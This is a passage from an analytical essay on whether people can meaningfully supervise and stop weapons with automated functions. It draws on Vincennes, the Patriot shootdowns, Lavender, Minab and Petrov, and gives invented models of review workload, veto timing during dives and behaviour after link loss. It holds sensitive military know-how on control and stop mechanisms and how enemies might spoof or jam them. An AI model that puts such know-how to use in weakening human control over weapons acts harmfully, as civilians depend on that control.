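On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship had Aegis, the most advanced air-defence system at sea, but a person made the decision. Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, a US Navy history, gives the sequence:

1. The airliner took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian speedboats at the time.
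2. An operator picked up a military identification signal, probably from an F-14 fighter on the ground at Bandar Abbas, and attributed it to the airliner.
3. A sailor checked the timetable of civilian flights and missed this one. The room was dark, the flight was late, and Bandar Abbas and Dubai were in different time zones.
4. The captain, William Rogers, asked about the aircraft by its track number, 4474. The computer had meanwhile given the airliner a different number and reassigned 4474 to an American jet that was landing on a carrier far away. The answer came back that 4474 was descending.
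5. The ship sent ten radio warnings, none of them on the air traffic control frequencies, and got no reply. Rogers fired when the aircraft was about ten miles away.

Data available on the ship showed that the airliner was climbing and transmitting a civilian signal. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) includes a review by the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who wrote that the sensor data were accurate and that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft. Kahn and colleagues cite the case as one in which Aegis correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected its output, but this does not fit the chairman's account, in which Aegis supplied correct data that people misread.

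The display was easy to misread. According to Cummings, it did not show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending, so controllers had to compare altitudes from different times, either in their heads or on scratch pads. Rogers had less than five minutes between learning of the aircraft and making his decision. He first heard it was descending with only 20 to 30 seconds left.

David Carlson, who commanded the nearby frigate USS Sides, correctly concluded that the aircraft was an airliner. He had pointed his missile radar at it, which would probably have made a fighter pilot react, but the aircraft did not respond. It also gave off no signals typical of an F-14 and kept climbing. Carlson did not tell the Vincennes's crew, because he assumed that their radar gave them a better picture than his own.

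The chairman thought that the altitude error had probably not been decisive and that Rogers had acted reasonably. Cox reports that others in the navy believed Rogers's own aggressiveness had got him into trouble. He had pursued the speedboats into Iranian waters against standing orders. If they were right, Rogers had caused part of the time pressure himself.

### The Patriot batteries, 2003

The crew of the Vincennes misread accurate data. In the Patriot shootdowns during the invasion of Iraq, by contrast, the machine was wrong and its supervisors did not stop it.

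The first victim was a British Tornado returning from a mission in March 2003. A Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The system queried the aircraft's electronic identification and received no reply. According to a summary of the official inquiry published by the British Ministry of Defence in 2004, the battery's crew had about one minute to decide. Cummings writes that Patriot operators have only ten seconds to veto the computer's solution. The crew also lacked a wider picture of the airspace because the battery's communications equipment had not arrived. The battery fired and killed both airmen. In the inquiry's view, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because its flight path was changing.

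The second shootdown followed from an attempt to add a human check. The psychologist John Hawley, who had worked on Patriot since the 1970s, led the US Army's study of the human errors involved. According to Hawley (2017) in *Patriot Wars*, commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so they left the system in automatic mode but kept its launchers on standby. It could not fire until somebody made a launcher ready.

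Then electromagnetic interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only that the crews should prepare. But in automatic mode the system fires as soon as a launcher is ready. The interceptor found no ballistic missile and homed in on an American F/A-18, killing the pilot.

An army board decided that the officer had enough evidence to abort after the launch, and recommended a reprimand. Hawley thinks this was hindsight. Both crews had trusted the system without question, as the army had trained them to do. He had warned in 1992 that automatic mode would lead to trouble, and an investigator who read his paper after the war told him it had predicted everything.

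A general described the supervisor's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks it is unrealistic to expect anyone to stay alert through that, and concludes that a system with a badly trained crew is fully automatic in practice, even if regulations require human control.

### Lavender and Minab

In two more recent controversies, people ordered the attacks, so the systems involved were decision-support systems rather than autonomous weapons. But a person who approves targets from a list faces the same difficulties as one who approves a weapon's choices.

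In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew website Local Call published accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers, who said that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. They said the army knew the system was wrong in about one case in ten, yet officers often spent only about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mostly to check that the person was a man.

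The Israeli army denied that it uses AI to identify militants or predict who is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, citing a December 2024 Washington Post article, think the reports that checks lasted seconds are probably wrong. They think the strikes reflected how much uncertainty Israeli commanders were willing to accept. There is no public record of review times to settle this. If the commanders' standards were the problem, more time per target would not have fixed it, because a supervisor who carefully applies a lax standard will still approve many wrong targets.

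On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a missile hit a primary school next to a Revolutionary Guards naval base in the Iranian city of Minab. *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel, 2026) reported at least 165 civilian deaths. Iranian state media, quoted by the Californian television station KEYT, counted 168 children and 14 adults killed. Newsweek later put the number of children at about 120.

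The most detailed explanation is outdated intelligence. According to CNN, people briefed on the preliminary findings said that US Central Command had created the coordinates from old information supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. Officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and that the strike probably reflected a common human error in wartime. Three CNN sources said in July that the Pentagon's software for developing targets had contained alerts to verify the old intelligence again, and that officers had ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

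Others blame over-reliance on AI. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) cites press reports in which American officials give this as one cause, alongside old intelligence and ignored warnings. The Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources and helps identify targets, had helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Palantir, which built it, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).

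These explanations may both be partly right. If the alerts existed, the officers who dismissed them were not deferring to a machine, since the alerts were prompts to check. But a thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. Rechecking each one for just an hour would have kept 42 people busy around the clock. Before the war, according to Kahn and colleagues, an American unit with Maven needed only 20 people for work that had taken more than 2,000 in Iraq in 2003. A staff that small may find targets quickly enough but has few people to spare for checking them.

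The official inquiry has not publicly settled this. In March a preliminary assessment found the United States at fault, and the military opened a formal investigation. Investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April. An official quoted by KEYT said the delay since then was because the failures went back years and involved several layers. The Pentagon had not released the findings by 26 November. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence was a failure to take all feasible precautions, a claim that does not depend on what part the software played.

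### Why Stanislav Petrov doubted the warning

The best-known supervisor to reject a machine's warning is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel. Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) describes the tension on the night of 26 September 1983. Three weeks earlier, Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people aboard, and the country was on alert for retaliation. Just after midnight, the satellite warning system Oko reported that the United States had launched one nuclear missile, then four more. Petrov correctly told his superiors that it was a false alarm. The satellite had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missile launches.

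Petrov explained his reasons to the Washington Post in 1999. He had often heard that an American nuclear attack would be massive, and he thought nobody would start a war with only five missiles. Soviet ground radars also showed nothing, although they would not have picked up real missiles until some minutes later. And he knew the satellite system was new and not fully reliable.

Petrov had a second source of information, a clear idea of what a real attack would look like, and a few minutes to think. He had only one alarm to consider, and his job was to assess it. He could also wait for the radars without endangering himself, whereas a Patriot crew may die if it waits and the anti-radiation missile is real. Even so, he later said he had been far from certain. Other officers in his position might have passed the warning on.

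### One thousand targets, one hundred mistakes

Suppose a system proposes 1,000 targets, 100 of them wrong, and a supervisor approves all the correct ones. If the supervisor catches 30 of the mistakes, 70 of the 970 attacks that go ahead, or about one in 14, hit something they should not. If the supervisor catches 90 of the mistakes, 10 of the 910 attacks do, or one in 91.

These could be the same person on different days. In a hypothetical example, a thorough check, with fresh images and a second source, takes six minutes and catches 90 per cent of mistakes, while a glance takes half a minute and catches 30 per cent. The supervisor works for ten hours, checks as many targets thoroughly as time allows, and glances at the rest.

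| Targets in ten hours | Average time for each | Targets checked thoroughly | Share of mistakes caught | Mistakes let through per 1,000 targets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 6 minutes | 100 | 90% | 10 |
| 200 | 3 minutes | 91 | 57% | 43 |
| 500 | 72 seconds | 64 | 38% | 62 |
| 1,000 | 36 seconds | 18 | 31% | 69 |

All the numbers are invented, but the pattern does not depend much on them. Doubling a supervisor's workload from 100 to 200 targets more than quadruples the rate of mistakes that get through. Going from 500 to 1,000 makes little further difference because the supervisor is already checking hardly any targets thoroughly. An army could restore the 90 per cent by using ten supervisors for 1,000 targets, but it would save much less labour.

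The calculation optimistically assumes that the supervisor never tires and does not start trusting the machine more after a long run of correct proposals. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which found that people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Better software may therefore lead supervisors to catch a smaller share of its mistakes, but still let fewer mistakes through overall. If only 10 of the 1,000 proposals were wrong and a complacent supervisor caught 3 of them, 7 mistakes would get through, compared with 10 for the careful supervisor of the worse system.

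A supervisor can catch mistakes without being able to tell them from correct targets. If 100 of 1,000 targets are mistakes, someone who rejects 300 at random will catch about 30 mistakes but also reject about 270 correct targets. To measure its supervisors' judgment, an army has to count both the mistakes they catch and the correct targets they reject, for instance by including known mistakes in training exercises.

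Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, points out that a person watching an autonomous weapon that keeps firing needs time to realise that something is wrong and work out what to do. If the weapon attacks a new target every 20 seconds and the supervisor needs a minute, it can attack three more targets before the supervisor responds.

### What helps, and by how much

The Tomahawk designers' solution was to show people the relevant data without recommending an answer. In a study cited by Cummings and Guerlain, pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft did better with a computer's advice than without it when the advice was right, and worse when it was wrong. The study's researchers likewise recommended that, unless an aid is perfectly reliable, it should display the situation and leave the choice of action to the pilot. Leaving the choice to a person is slower, and speed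 is usually why an army wanted the aid.

Some improvements are easy to make. After the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs suggested that the main display should show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. Adding explanations to a machine's advice is less clearly useful. Research cited by Kahn and colleagues suggests that simplistic or demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. According to the same research, designs that make people check the output for themselves work best.

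Holding people accountable seems to help as well. In a flight-simulation experiment that Cummings describes, participants who had to justify their decisions made fewer automation-bias errors and performed better overall. She does not say how many fewer errors they made. She also recommends keeping the number of people involved in a decision small, because people in a group feel less responsible for the result.

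That advice conflicts with the common idea of adding a second reviewer. A second reviewer's value depends on what that person can see. If two people each catch 30 per cent of mistakes independently, together they catch 51 per cent, because 49 per cent get past both (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). If both look at the same old photograph of a building that has since become a school, the second adds almost nothing, and newer images would help more than a second reviewer. None of the experiments above directly measured the effect of independent information, but Petrov and Carlson both had it, though Carlson did not share his.

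The best figure for the effect of training is the difference between the West Point cadets and the comparison group when the advice was wrong, 8 per cent against 18 per cent. Training probably explains only part of that difference, because the cadets also had more technical education and took the test three years later, when AI was more familiar. Cummings reports conflicting evidence on whether training reduces automation bias at all, and CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* finds that a system's interface contributes to it even among highly trained people such as pilots.

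Hawley thinks the kind of training matters. Before 2003, Patriot crews practised rote drills. He would rather give them hard cases in which the system is wrong, so that they learn when to trust it. The army has since added false tracks like those of 2003 to its courses, and instructors now teach crews to question the system's classifications. But by 2017 the courses were not much longer, and the army still moved people to other jobs before they became really proficient. In tests of new Patriot software, crews kept making the same sort of mistakes, particularly when events departed from the script.

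## What does it take to stop an attack that has begun?

A supervisor who notices a machine's mistake still needs a way to stop the attack. Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, "an attack shall be cancelled or suspended" once it becomes apparent that the target is protected or that the expected civilian harm is excessive.

### Whom the duty binds

That sentence of the treaty does not specify who must cancel an attack, whereas the duties in the same article to verify targets and choose weapons carefully fall on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Quéguiner (2006), in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, argues that the duty to cancel binds planners who discover an error in their plan, but above all the people carrying out the attack, because they may see things the planners could not. For example, a tank driver ordered to fire at a bridge may notice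 that fleeing civilians have taken shelter under it. The driver must at least suspend the attack and ask for confirmation, and cannot use the orders as an excuse.

Quéguiner gives two examples from NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia in 1999. On 14 April, after several attacks on a convoy, planners began to doubt that it was military, because Yugoslav forces did not usually travel in such large convoys. They suspended the operation for more than 20 minutes and sent a slower aircraft to look. When its crew reported civilian vehicles among the military ones, the planners cancelled all further attacks. In the second example, a pilot had already launched a guided weapon at a radar when he noticed a church nearby, and he steered the weapon into some woods.

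In both cases a person was looking at the target. If nobody is watching an autonomous weapon, nothing can "become apparent" to anyone, and an army might argue that the duty to cancel never arises. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) closes much of this gap by applying the duty to take precautions to the choice of weapon. If an army could feasibly use another weapon that lets a person intervene, and this would reduce civilian harm, the duty may require that weapon. The same reasoning may oblige a commander to pick an autonomous weapon that can be deactivated quickly over one that can't, and on this view people who choose a weapon they cannot stop have to justify that choice.

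Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, denies that the law requires human judgment in targeting, but he writes that all autonomous weapons must be able to cancel an attack, on evidence either from outside or from their own sensors. For weapons such as cannon, he says the duty to cancel ends at launch, because nobody can call back a shot. The difference in flight time justifies requiring more of an autonomous munition. A shell usually lands within a minute or two, but if a munition searches for an hour, the traffic below has plenty of time to change.

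A weapon can sometimes stop an attack using its own sensors. Sari notes that the Harpy breaks off automatically if the radar it is diving at stops transmitting. But this mechanism would not stop the attack if an ambulance parked beside a radar that kept transmitting.

Sari sees three ways to meet the duties that still apply after activation. The weapon can send its sensor data to a person, which slows the attack. Engineers can automate the legal assessment, though current systems cannot assess proportionality. Or they can program the weapon to disengage whenever it detects a risk to civilians, which makes it much less useful. Sari does not think the law always requires a person at this stage. If human involvement would remove nearly all of the military advantage, he would allow a machine to verify the target on its own, provided it can do so reliably enough and the military benefit outweighs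 the likely harm.

### Four ways to intervene

People can intervene after launch in four ways. They can veto one target, recall the weapon, change its parameters or deactivate it permanently.

| Power | What the person must know | Data link | Who needs the authority | Time available |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Veto | What the weapon is about to hit | Two-way, with pictures | The operator | Seconds |
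| Recall | That the mission should end | One-way is enough | The operator or the commander | Minutes, until a dive begins |
| Change of parameters | How conditions in the area have changed | One-way, preferably with confirmation | Whoever set the original limits | Minutes |
| Deactivation | That the weapon must not attack again | One-way, or none if a timer does it | Anyone responsible for the mission | Seconds to minutes |

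Operators of some loitering munitions can already call off an attack very late. The War Zone's *Flying a Suicide Drone From the Back of a Marine Corps UH-1* describes a test in which an operator in a helicopter made a Hero 400EC munition lock on to floating hulks and metal containers and begin its attack, then aborted each attack before impact. The War Zone's *Secretive Army Suicide Drone Smashed Mock Air Defenses During Advanced War Games* explains that this kind of control lets the operator see through the weapon's camera until impact and steer away if bystanders appear. This is easiest on a test range with a good radio link.

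A recall requires less information than a veto. A commander who hears of a ceasefire, for example, can call back every munition without seeing the images from any of them. Operators of the Switchblade, an American munition, can call it off and recover it if they see that it no longer has a target, according to Popular Science's *Everything to know about Switchblades, the attack drones the US gave Ukraine*.

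Whether people can stop an attack that has begun is largely a design choice. Israel Aerospace Industries makes both the Harpy and the Harop. According to DefenseMirror's *Precision in the Skies*, the Harpy hunts radars on its own on missions of up to nine hours, while an operator can supervise the Harop remotely and abort its mission.

An officer who can change the munition's parameters could shrink its search box after learning that refugees are using a road inside it, without changing the rest of the mission. The officer could also enlarge the box. That would amount to a new decision to attack, so it makes sense to let an operator narrow the limits but require the commander's approval to widen them.

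Unlike recall, deactivation is permanent. A recalled munition still has a working warhead and targeting software, and somebody can send it out again. If the software malfunctions and does not respond to commands, only a separate circuit that disarms the warhead is likely to help.

Winter, in JURIST, sets out a scale of possible requirements, from the ability to cancel, suspend and modify attacks up to direct control "at all times". He favours supervision throughout the operation and the ability to intervene. He is right to ask for both, because an operator can stop a mistaken attack only if they can see the mistake and have an abort command.

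### How long is the dive?

A veto takes time, and a diving munition may not leave enough. If the dive covers a distance L at speed v, it lasts L/v seconds. From this the operator loses the delay of the video, the time needed to recognise that something is wrong, the time needed to decide and press the button, the delay of the command, and the time the munition needs to pull away:

margin = L/v − (video delay + recognition + reaction + command delay + pull-away)

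Suppose that the radio link adds half a second in each direction, the operator needs six seconds to recognise a civilian truck beside the tank and two more to react, and the munition needs three seconds to pull clear. Stopping the attack would then take 12 seconds. These times are invented, but a real munition's speed gives a sense of scale. The Vertical Flight Society's *Database of One-Way Attack Drones* (2023) lists a top speed of 100 kilometres an hour, or about 28 metres a second, for the Pilum, a small Ukrainian munition.

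| Dive | Duration | Margin after 12 seconds of delays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 metres at 28 metres a second | 36 seconds | 24 seconds |
| 1,000 metres at 50 metres a second | 20 seconds | 8 seconds |
| 500 metres at 50 metres a second | 10 seconds | None (2 seconds too late) |
| 1,000 metres at 100 metres a second | 10 seconds | None (2 seconds too late) |

In the two short dives, the operator has the button and the legal authority to veto the strike, but the munition hits before the command can take effect, even if the truck was in view from the start.

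Even with a positive margin, the veto is not reliable, because the operator cannot abort in response to anything that happens in the last 12 seconds. A truck at 50 kilometres an hour covers 167 metres in that time, so it can be well clear of the tank at the operator's last chance to abort and beside it when the munition strikes. This is true even for the 36-second dive.

The improvement with the smallest drawback is to make the munition signal its target to the operator before it dives. A 500-metre dive alone is two seconds too short for the operator to stop the attack, but ten seconds' notice would leave eight seconds to spare. The army loses little by waiting, because the munition can follow a moving vehicle, unless the vehicle reaches cover or its crew shoots the munition down.

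### One operator, ten munitions

If the same operator supervises ten munitions and they find their targets at even intervals over the hour, one dives every six minutes, and the operator has time for each. But military vehicles often travel together, so the more likely problem is that all ten munitions find the same column at once.

The operator needs eight seconds of undivided attention for each picture, six to recognise a problem and two to react. In the 20-second dive, the first picture arrives after half a second, so the operator finishes with it at 8.5 seconds and with the second at 16.5. A veto on the second target reaches the munition at 17 seconds, and the three-second pull-away ends at 20, just in time. A decision on any further picture comes at least four seconds after impact. Eight of the ten munitions therefore strike without anyone having judged their targets, although the operator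 was nominally supervising all ten.

If the munitions had to wait for approval instead, the operator would need 80 seconds to review all ten pictures. By then a column moving at 50 kilometres an hour would be more than a kilometre further on, and perhaps under trees. An army that wants ten simultaneous strikes will object to the delay, but it could assign five operators, each with time to judge two targets.

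A single command that stops all ten munitions would also help. If the first picture shows a school bus, the operator can break off every attack at 8.5 seconds and check afterwards which of the others were correct. This would also stop up to nine lawful attacks, some of which the operator may not get another chance to make.

### When the link fails

All of this requires a working link, which terrain alone can break. According to Janes, the Switchblade 300 had a range of 10 kilometres because its antenna needed a direct line of sight to the operator. The range is longer when a larger drone launches it and relays the signal from higher up. AeroVironment's product page, *Switchblade® 600*, gives that larger model a range beyond 40 kilometres and says that relays can extend attacks towards 90 kilometres. But a relay is another device that can fail or that an enemy can shoot down.

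When a link fails, the weapon follows the response its makers or users programmed. It may circle and wait, climb to regain the signal, fly home, destroy itself or continue the attack. The signal's return needs planning too, as a U.S. Air Force accident report on a much larger drone illustrates. The drone had just touched down, and its pilot had set the throttle to idle, when the ground station lost contact. As programmed, the drone set its engine to full power and took off again. Six seconds later the link came back, and control passed automatically to the pilot, whose throttle was still at idle.

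A munition could act on the same kind of outdated command. Suppose an operator approves a strike on a tank, the link drops for a minute, and the approval reaches the munition after a bus has pulled up next to the tank. An approval that expires after a few seconds would prevent this.

### Jamming and the final approach in Ukraine

In Ukraine, both sides jam each other's drones on a huge scale. The radio link between pilot and drone is weakest at the end of an attack, when the drone drops behind trees and buildings and comes close to any jammer the target carries. Max Makarchuk, who led work on AI at the Ukrainian government's defence technology programme Brave1, told Reuters in October 2024 that most units flying small attack drones hit their targets 30 to 50 per cent of the time, and that the rate for new pilots could be as low as 10 per cent. He expected AI guidance to raise the hit rate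 to about 80 per cent. Makarchuk was promoting the technology, however, and a hit rate doesn't measure how many of the targets were the right ones.

The usual remedy is to automate only the final approach. The pilot flies the drone towards the target and marks it on the screen, and an onboard tracker steers the rest of the way. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells a module that does this for roughly the last 500 metres. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that Auterion would supply 33,000 guidance kits to Ukraine by the end of the year under a Pentagon contract.

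A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 500 metres in 18 seconds. If it has lost its link to the operator, nobody can stop the attack during that time, and a truck on the road can travel 250 metres. Makers added autonomy for when the link fails, so drones rely on it mainly when a person has little or no ability to override it.

These drones mostly fall outside the definitions of an autonomous weapon because a person has chosen the specific target. The ICRC said in 2026 that almost all autonomous weapons have a human operator who supervises them in real time and can intervene. That statement describes air defences and similar systems reasonably well, but it leaves out tens of thousands of these drones, whose pilots may lose contact before impact.

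Some weapons in the war may be able to operate without human supervision. Trabucco and Heller mention the Russian Lancet and the Ukrainian Punisher, which have autonomous functions but normally fly under supervision. They could not establish whether either side had ever used them without it. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service said that a newer Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself, using an Nvidia Jetson Orin computer. If that is right, the V2U needs no link to an operator at any stage, and the last chance for a person to prevent a mistake may be at launch. The description comes from Russia's enemy and is based on wrecks, so it is better evidence of the drone's equipment than of how Russian units use it.

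Both armies also get around jamming without autonomy, by flying drones that unroll a thin optical fibre behind them, commonly 10 to 20 kilometres long. Radio jamming has no effect on the fibre, so the pilot keeps a clear picture and full control until impact. The fibre can snag or break, and the spool adds weight, but its wide use suggests that armies will accept some inconvenience to keep a pilot in control when this also brings more hits.

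### Attack or abort when contact is lost?

Someone has to decide in advance what a supervised munition does if it loses contact. In a hypothetical example, ten of every hundred munitions have picked a wrong target. Operators with a working link veto six of those ten and never veto a correct target.

| Share of attacks that lose contact | Default: attack | Default: abort |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 90 correct hits, 4 mistakes | 90 correct hits, 4 mistakes |
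| Half | 90 correct hits, 7 mistakes | 45 correct hits, 2 mistakes |
| Nine in ten | 90 correct hits, 9.4 mistakes | 9 correct hits, 0.4 mistakes |

Commanders can object that if a munition aborts whenever it loses contact, an enemy with a cheap jammer can defeat it without shooting at it. Under heavy jamming, the army in the example loses nine-tenths of its hits, possibly while its own troops are waiting for support.

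Attacking by default also carries military risks. If a munition is out of contact, its operators cannot call it off when friendly troops advance into its search area or a ceasefire begins. An enemy can also cut the link and then deploy a decoy that a human operator would have rejected.

The table also shows why the pressure to attack by default grows as jamming gets worse. The two defaults produce the same result when links are good, but aborting by default loses nearly all the hits when links are bad. An army is therefore most tempted to drop this safeguard when its operators can catch the fewest mistakes.

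Whether a munition should abort after losing contact with its operator could sensibly depend on when contact fails. If a person approved a strike on a particular tank five seconds earlier, continuing is not very different from firing an ordinary guided missile. Aborting makes much more sense if the munition is still searching and no one has seen its next target, at least where there is civilian traffic. The case for aborting is weaker when the targets are warships on the open sea.

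### Timers, and what mines have taught

When nobody can reach a weapon, a built-in mechanism can still end its ability to attack. The terms for such mechanisms come from the law on mines. A self-destruction mechanism blows the mine up, while a self-neutralisation mechanism makes it inoperable but leaves it intact. Self-deactivation makes the mine inoperable when an essential component, such as a battery, runs out permanently.

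The oldest of these rules are in the 1907 Hague convention on naval mines, which forbids unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes must become harmless when they miss. The ICRC treats contact mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons because they explode without any further human decision.

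A time limit that starts when control ends suits loitering munitions well, but an hour is too long. A mine in a two-knot current drifts less than four kilometres in an hour, a distance that a munition flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers in a little over two minutes.

Because timers sometimes fail, the CCW's amended Protocol II of 1996 also limits failure rates for anti-personnel mines that artillery or aircraft scatter over an area. No more than 10 per cent of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine also needs a back-up self-deactivation feature, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days. If the two mechanisms fail independently, the back-up may fail in no more than one case in a hundred (0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001).

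The ICRC wants a similar arrangement for autonomous weapons that people cannot supervise and deactivate in time. These weapons would need an effective self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism, and a back-up that stops them from working once they no longer serve the purpose they were launched for. The Convention on Cluster Munitions provides a precedent. It exempts weapons with fewer than ten submunitions from its ban if, among other conditions, each submunition is designed to detect and engage a single target object and has electronic self-destruction and self-deactivation features.

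Each mechanism has drawbacks when used in an airborne munition. A munition that destroys itself over a town showers it with fragments, and one that neutralises itself leaves explosives for somebody to clear. Most small munitions will come down when their flight battery runs out, but the warhead may still explode.

Governments disagree about how far such devices can fulfil the duty to take precautions. SIPRI (2021), a report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, records that the United States and France had suggested building precautions, such as fail-safe or self-destruction mechanisms, into weapons. Other states and experts replied that the duty applies to people, who cannot delegate the necessary evaluation to a device. The ICRC thinks these features do not fulfil the duty on their own but matter when a commander chooses between weapons.

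The experience with mines supports the sceptics. A mine with a 30-day timer that works perfectly can still kill a child on day 29. An overwhelming majority of states judged the 1996 restrictions on anti-personnel mines insufficient and banned the mines altogether in 1997. A timer limits how long a weapon can do harm, but it cannot cancel an attack if a bus arrives. Boulanin and colleagues therefore group fail-safe mechanisms with limits on where and how long a weapon operates, and treat supervision and intervention as a separate kind of control.

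### The same mistake, many times over

Scharre is more worried about a fault that causes many wrong attacks than about a single one. In his account, the damage a weapon can do depends on how hazardous its task is and how long a fault lasts before a person corrects it. If a weapon waits for approval after every engagement, its operator can stop it before the next one. A faulty autonomous weapon could keep attacking until it runs out of ammunition, and if others of the same type share the fault, they may all fail together. Scharre calls the worst case "mass fratricide", in which large numbers of weapons attack their own side.

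A loitering munition can attack only once, but an army can launch hundreds. Suppose 200 are in the air, their shared software mistakes one model of bus for a troop carrier, and each munition comes across such a bus once every half hour on average. If somebody takes five minutes to discover the fault and recall them all, they will have hit about 30 buses. A recall within one minute would reduce this to about seven.

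Vetoing targets one at a time is a slow way to guard against a fault that the whole fleet shares, because each operator has to discover it separately. It is more effective to have a way to report the first mistake immediately and an officer with the authority to recall the whole fleet on little evidence. That authority may be harder to arrange than the radio signal for the recall, since the officer will sometimes ground 200 working munitions in the middle of a battle because of a false alarm.

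Human approval does not prevent large numbers of mistakes. Friendly fire caused 24 per cent of American casualties in the 1991 Gulf War, according to figures that Trabucco and Heller cite. But soldiers' mistakes vary, so Scharre's argument is more about the worst day than the average one. A type of munition could cause fewer accidents than soldiers over a whole war but still cause more in one afternoon than an army can tolerate.

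Scharre does not think testing can remove this risk, because a complex weapon can interact with its surroundings in more ways than anyone can check. His argument is strongest for large fleets with frequent software updates, and weak for a few simple weapons that have worked for years in the same conditions.

### Can an enemy use the stop command?

A remote stop command gives the enemy a new way to defeat a weapon. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) lists hacking, spoofing and other countermeasures among the reasons autonomous weapons are less reliable in war than in peacetime. Military links have not always been secure. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2009 that Iraqi insurgents had used $26 software to watch live video from American drones, because the signal was unencrypted. They could not control the drones, however.

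Engineers can make it very hard for an enemy to forge a stop command by having the munition accept only commands that carry a valid code computed with a secret key. The code must change each time, or the enemy could record a genuine stop command and play it back later. If every munition holds the same key, an enemy who captures one intact may be able to stop them all. Giving each munition its own key avoids this, but the army then has to send a separate command to each one to stop the whole fleet.

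If the munition aborts whenever it loses contact, the enemy can trigger an abort by jamming the link instead of forging a command, and encryption cannot prevent jamming.

A false stop command usually does less damage than other false commands. It wastes a munition, whereas a false command to change the munition's parameters could send it against the army's own troops. This is a reason to give the stop command its own simple receiver, which can disarm the weapon but cannot choose a target or enlarge the search area. A hacker who broke into that receiver could only stop attacks.

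If an enemy could use the stop control to switch off a ship's Phalanx defensive gun ten seconds before a missile arrives, the crew might die. But because the crew is on board, they can use a stop switch wired directly to the gun, which no radio signal can reach. An operator can stop a loitering munition 40 kilometres away only if it has a radio receiver, but a false stop would more often result in a failed attack than the loss of a ship.

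## Can limits set before launch replace supervision during the attack?

A veto can come too late, and jamming can block a stop command. An army could respond by having commanders exercise their judgment earlier, at activation, when they choose the weapon, place, time and type of target so that they can foresee the attack's effects. For example, Schmitt and Thurnher proposed setting casualty thresholds in advance.

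### Judgment at activation

Robert Work, the US deputy secretary of defense from 2014 to 2017, argues in CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) that if a person deliberately starts a sequence of actions to carry out a lawful attack, the weapon can complete it alone and the standard of appropriate human judgment is still met. The person must know enough about the weapon, the intended target and the surroundings, including whether civilians are there, but need not supervise the weapon after launch.

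Robert Work's main example is the CBU-105, which American aircraft used in Iraq in 2003. It releases 40 small warheads called skeets, and each one finds an armoured vehicle and attacks it within seconds. A rule requiring a person in the loop would mean using 40 operators, each watching one skeet. Work fears that such a rule would push commanders back to less precise, unguided weapons. In the Second World War, half of the American bombs dropped on Germany landed more than 3,300 feet from their targets.

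The CBU-105's skeets are weak support for letting weapons search on their own, and Work himself calls the CBU-105 semi-autonomous. One CBU-105 typically covers an area of 1,500 by 500 feet, a person has already chosen the group of vehicles to attack, and the skeets search for only a few seconds, so little can change. The loitering munition in the earlier example searches for an hour, over an area more than 1,400 times as large.

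He is more cautious about weapons that do search. After the 1991 Gulf War, the American military developed a small munition called LOCAAS to hunt mobile missile launchers. It could fly 70 miles and then search 62 square miles. It did well in tests, but Pentagon leaders never fielded it because they thought the risk of hitting the wrong thing was too high, especially with a larger area or a longer mission. According to CNAS, a data link could have solved this, but it would have cost more and created new vulnerabilities.

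CAPTOR, the anti-submarine mine, was a much better candidate for relying on limits set before launch. Nothing civilian travelled under water, the mine ignored ships on the surface, and friendly submarine crews knew where the minefields were. A commander could therefore foresee nearly everything it might attack, even months ahead.

The Tomahawk anti-ship missile of the early 1980s falls between these two. If it found no ship at the expected position, it searched the whole area that the ship could have reached since launch. A ship moving at 30 knots can be anywhere within 5 nautical miles of where it started after ten minutes, and within 10 after twenty. Doubling the delay quadruples the search area, from about 79 to 314 square nautical miles. A merchant ship may be anywhere in that area.

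### What can change after launch

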